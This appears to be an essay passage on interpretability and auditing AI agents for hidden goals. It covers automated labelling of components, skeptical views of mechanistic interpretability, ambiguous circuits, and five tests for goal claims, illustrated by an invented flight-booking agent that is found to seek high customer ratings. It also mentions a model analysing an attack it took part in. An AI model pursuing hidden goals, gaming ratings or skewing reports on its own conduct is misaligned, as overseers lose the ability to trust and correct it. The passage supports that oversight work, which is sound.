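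### Leaving the reading to AI systems

A large network may have millions of components, so researchers increasingly use language models to label them. Barez and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which one model reads texts that activate a component and proposes a label. A second model, given only the label, predicts how active the component will be on new texts. If its predictions match the real activations, the label is probably informative.

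This check is useful, but it doesn't catch every mistake. A model that misunderstands one component may misunderstand thousands of others in the same way, and people may trust a polished report too readily. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend that experts review a random sample of the explanations without knowing which ones have already passed other checks. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) also cautions that explanations written by models are not a reliable guide to what happens inside them. It is also unclear whether automated investigators benefit much from internal tools. On AuditBench, varying the prompts helped more.

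It is harder to say what people learn from an account that only a machine can follow. Suppose an AI system reports that an agent is trying to gain access to a server, and supports this with an analysis of two million connections. People can understand the conclusion even though nobody can follow the analysis. Similarly, people can know from a blood test that they are short of iron without understanding the chemistry, provided they have good reason to trust the laboratory.

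Barez and colleagues propose a way to measure whether an explanation helps people:

$$\text{utility} = P(\text{correct prediction with it}) - P(\text{correct prediction without it}).$$

If people predict an agent's next move correctly 60% of the time without the report and 85% of the time with it, the report's utility is 25 percentage points. By this measure, a one-sentence conclusion can let people know a goal even if they can't follow the reasoning behind the conclusion.

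The arrangement works less well if the goal involves a concept that people lack, because they won't know what to predict. It also works less well if the AI system reports that there is no dangerous goal, because that gives people little to check. Laboratories don't usually have a stake in the result, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol helped analyse an attack it had taken part in. So people can learn a goal from a machine's account only if they can understand the conclusion and test it without relying on the same machine.

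### Whether large networks have short explanations

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that any of this detailed reading will succeed. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the contributions of every neuron. The weights of an advanced AI model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short explanation captured what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. A short explanation also leaves out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

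They also point to the field's record of findings that held up poorly under further testing. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a decision, barely changed in one study when experimenters set layers of the network to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but researchers found a different pattern when they tried another dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how a 70-billion-parameter model performed one task, and the parts they found worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

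The argument from size is a strong objection to giving a complete account of how an agent works, but a weaker objection to identifying its goal. "It is trying to checkmate its opponent" is a short and accurate description of a chess program's goal, although it leaves out nearly everything about how the program chooses its moves. Rare cases are still a problem. For example, an agent that aims to "protect the user's files" might do many different things when the user asks it to delete them, and we can't tell which from the short description.

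*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies that the field has produced useful results, such as a leading image classifier in 2013 and improvements to newer kinds of language model. These results show that looking inside a model can help engineers build better systems, but they don't show that it can find goals. Evidence more relevant to that question has appeared since Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote, including the sparse circuits and the experiments on unspoken concepts in Claude.

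The two sides are also closer than they first appear, because Hendrycks and Hiscott favour studying and steering patterns of activity across many units, which still means looking inside the network. Much of the evidence about what agents pursue has come from studying such patterns. Mini and colleagues, for example, weakened the maze network's attraction to cheese without tracing how each weight contributed to it.

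In *Neel Nanda on the Race to Read AI Minds*, Nanda says he sees no realistic way to understand models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead. Interpretability can still be used alongside behavioural tests and monitoring, because even an unreliable method is useful if it catches some of what the others miss.

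Barez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their 2026 survey. They find real progress in labelling components, tracing circuits and changing behaviour, but report that many behaviours remain unexplained and that findings often don't carry over to new kinds of input. Researchers also lack common standards for comparing methods. Many papers assume that understanding a model makes it safer, but Barez and colleagues conclude that this assumption is largely untested.

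### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a small network can have more than one good explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logical functions such as "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, $a$ and $b$, is 1. There are at least two ways to build this function from simpler logic gates: check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or check whether only $a$ is 1 or only $b$ is 1.

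| $a$ | $b$ | $a$ or $b$ | $a$ and $b$ | only $a$ | only $b$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Looking inside a network may not show which method it uses, even though the two methods reach the same outputs through different intermediate steps. Imagine a network whose left half computes the middle two columns and whose right half computes "only $a$" and "only $b$". Each half can produce the output alone, so an investigator who isolates either one will find a circuit that works perfectly.

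A single unit can also be read in two ways. Suppose its activation is the number of its two inputs, $a$ and $b$, that are on. The unit computes "$a$ or $b$" if the investigator counts it as active at 1 or 2, and "$a$ and $b$" if the investigator counts it as active only at 2.

Méloux and colleagues found both kinds of ambiguity in a real network with two hidden layers of three units each. Several circuits computed the function without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Interventions didn't resolve these ambiguities. The researchers changed an intermediate value in a proposed algorithm, made the matching change in the network, and compared the results. Two different algorithms matched the network perfectly, each in more than one place.

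They could find so many explanations because the network was small enough to search exhaustively. Nobody can try every circuit in a large network, so it is unclear how common the problem is there. Further work may also reconcile rival accounts. Barez and colleagues note that researchers explained how small networks learn a certain kind of algebra one way in 2023 and another way in 2024. In 2025, a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete and proposed a broader one that covered them.

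This ambiguity is a bigger problem for explaining a network completely than for identifying its goal. Under both explanations, the logic network detects whether exactly one input is on. Two investigators could likewise disagree about how an agent finds its way to a place and still agree on where it is going. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who need an explanation only to predict or change behaviour can accept several. But if two accounts of an agent's goal imply different behaviour in some situation, the investigator has to create that situation or find another way to choose between them.

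### Tests for a claimed goal

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that explanations of a network should describe causes and be falsifiable. Claims about a network's goals should meet the same standard, and the difficulties described so far suggest five tests for such claims.

Investigators should state their claim, and what would count against it, before they search for evidence. Suppose they check 100 components that have nothing to do with the goal, and each has a 5% chance of looking relevant by accident. The chance that at least one looks relevant is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or more than 99%. Investigators often can't think of the right goal until they have looked at some data, and that is fine as long as they test it on new data.

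A claim about an agent's goal should also predict what the agent will do in new situations, especially when its usual route to that goal is blocked. Otherwise, the claim may only summarise the cases already seen.

Next, changing the internal representation of the goal should change what the agent pursues. Barez and colleagues describe measures that help here. Necessity is the share of a behaviour that disappears when the investigator removes a component:

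$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{behaviour with the component removed}}{\text{normal behaviour}}.$$

Specificity is the effect on that behaviour as a share of the effects on all the behaviours tested. A low value suggests that the intervention caused general damage.

The claim should then do better than rival explanations of the same evidence, because internal evidence often fits several goals. For example, the Sokoban network's plans fit both "find a target for every box" and "find a box for every target".

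Finally, investigators should be able to find such a goal in a model where nobody planted it. The results of Szablewski and colleagues suggest that success with planted goals may not carry over to natural ones. Investigators have no known answer to check a natural goal against, which makes the other four tests even more important.

### The tests applied to an invented claim

Auditors of an AI agent that books flights might notice that it often recommends an airline called Northwind, and that a component they have labelled "Northwind" is active while the agent compares flights. They might then suspect that the agent has a standing goal of getting customers to fly with Northwind.

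They write down this claim and their prediction that if Northwind's booking page stops working, an agent with this goal will look for another way to book with Northwind, whereas an agent with a mere habit will move on to the next airline. They then test the prediction on 100 new requests in which Northwind's booking page is down and Northwind is neither the cheapest option nor the first on the list. In 70 of them, the agent suggests telephoning Northwind or waiting until the page works again, which supports the claim so far.

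The auditors next remove the "Northwind" component during ordinary bookings. The agent then recommends Northwind to 20% of customers, down from 80%, which gives a necessity of 0.75. Its choice of hotels changes by 10 percentage points and its advice on visas by 5, so the specificity is $60/(60+10+5) = 0.8$. When the auditors replace the representation of Northwind with that of a rival, Southwind, the agent books Southwind and finds ways around the obstacles they set up.

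The agent may instead be seeking good customer ratings, with a Northwind booking as a sub-goal. Its developers trained it partly on those ratings, and Northwind's passengers give high ones. This larger goal would explain the result of the swap just as well, because the auditors would have changed only the sub-goal.

To separate the two explanations, they show the agent records in which a different airline has the highest ratings. They expect an agent devoted to Northwind to recommend it 90% of the time even then, and one that seeks ratings to do so only 20% of the time. In ten requests, the agent recommends Northwind three times. If the requests are independent, the evidence favours the ratings explanation by a factor of

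$$\left(\frac{0.2}{0.9}\right)^3 \left(\frac{0.8}{0.1}\right)^7 \approx 23{,}000.$$

The original claim has failed, but the strength of the evidence against it depends on how precise the predictions were. If the auditors had expected 60% and 30%, the same ten requests would favour ratings by a factor of only about 6.

The auditors now have a new claim, that the agent seeks high ratings, and have to test it on new requests. Nobody planted this goal deliberately, so the auditors also need to know whether their tools can reliably detect a goal that arose by accident. They could try the tools on other versions of the agent. Suppose the tools report a ratings goal in nine of ten copies that researchers trained to have one, but also in five of ten copies that were never exposed to ratings. A positive report would be only 1.8 times as likely for an agent with the goal as for one without it. The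 auditors would have to rely mainly on what the agent does when the action that would earn a good rating is not the one that would produce a good booking.
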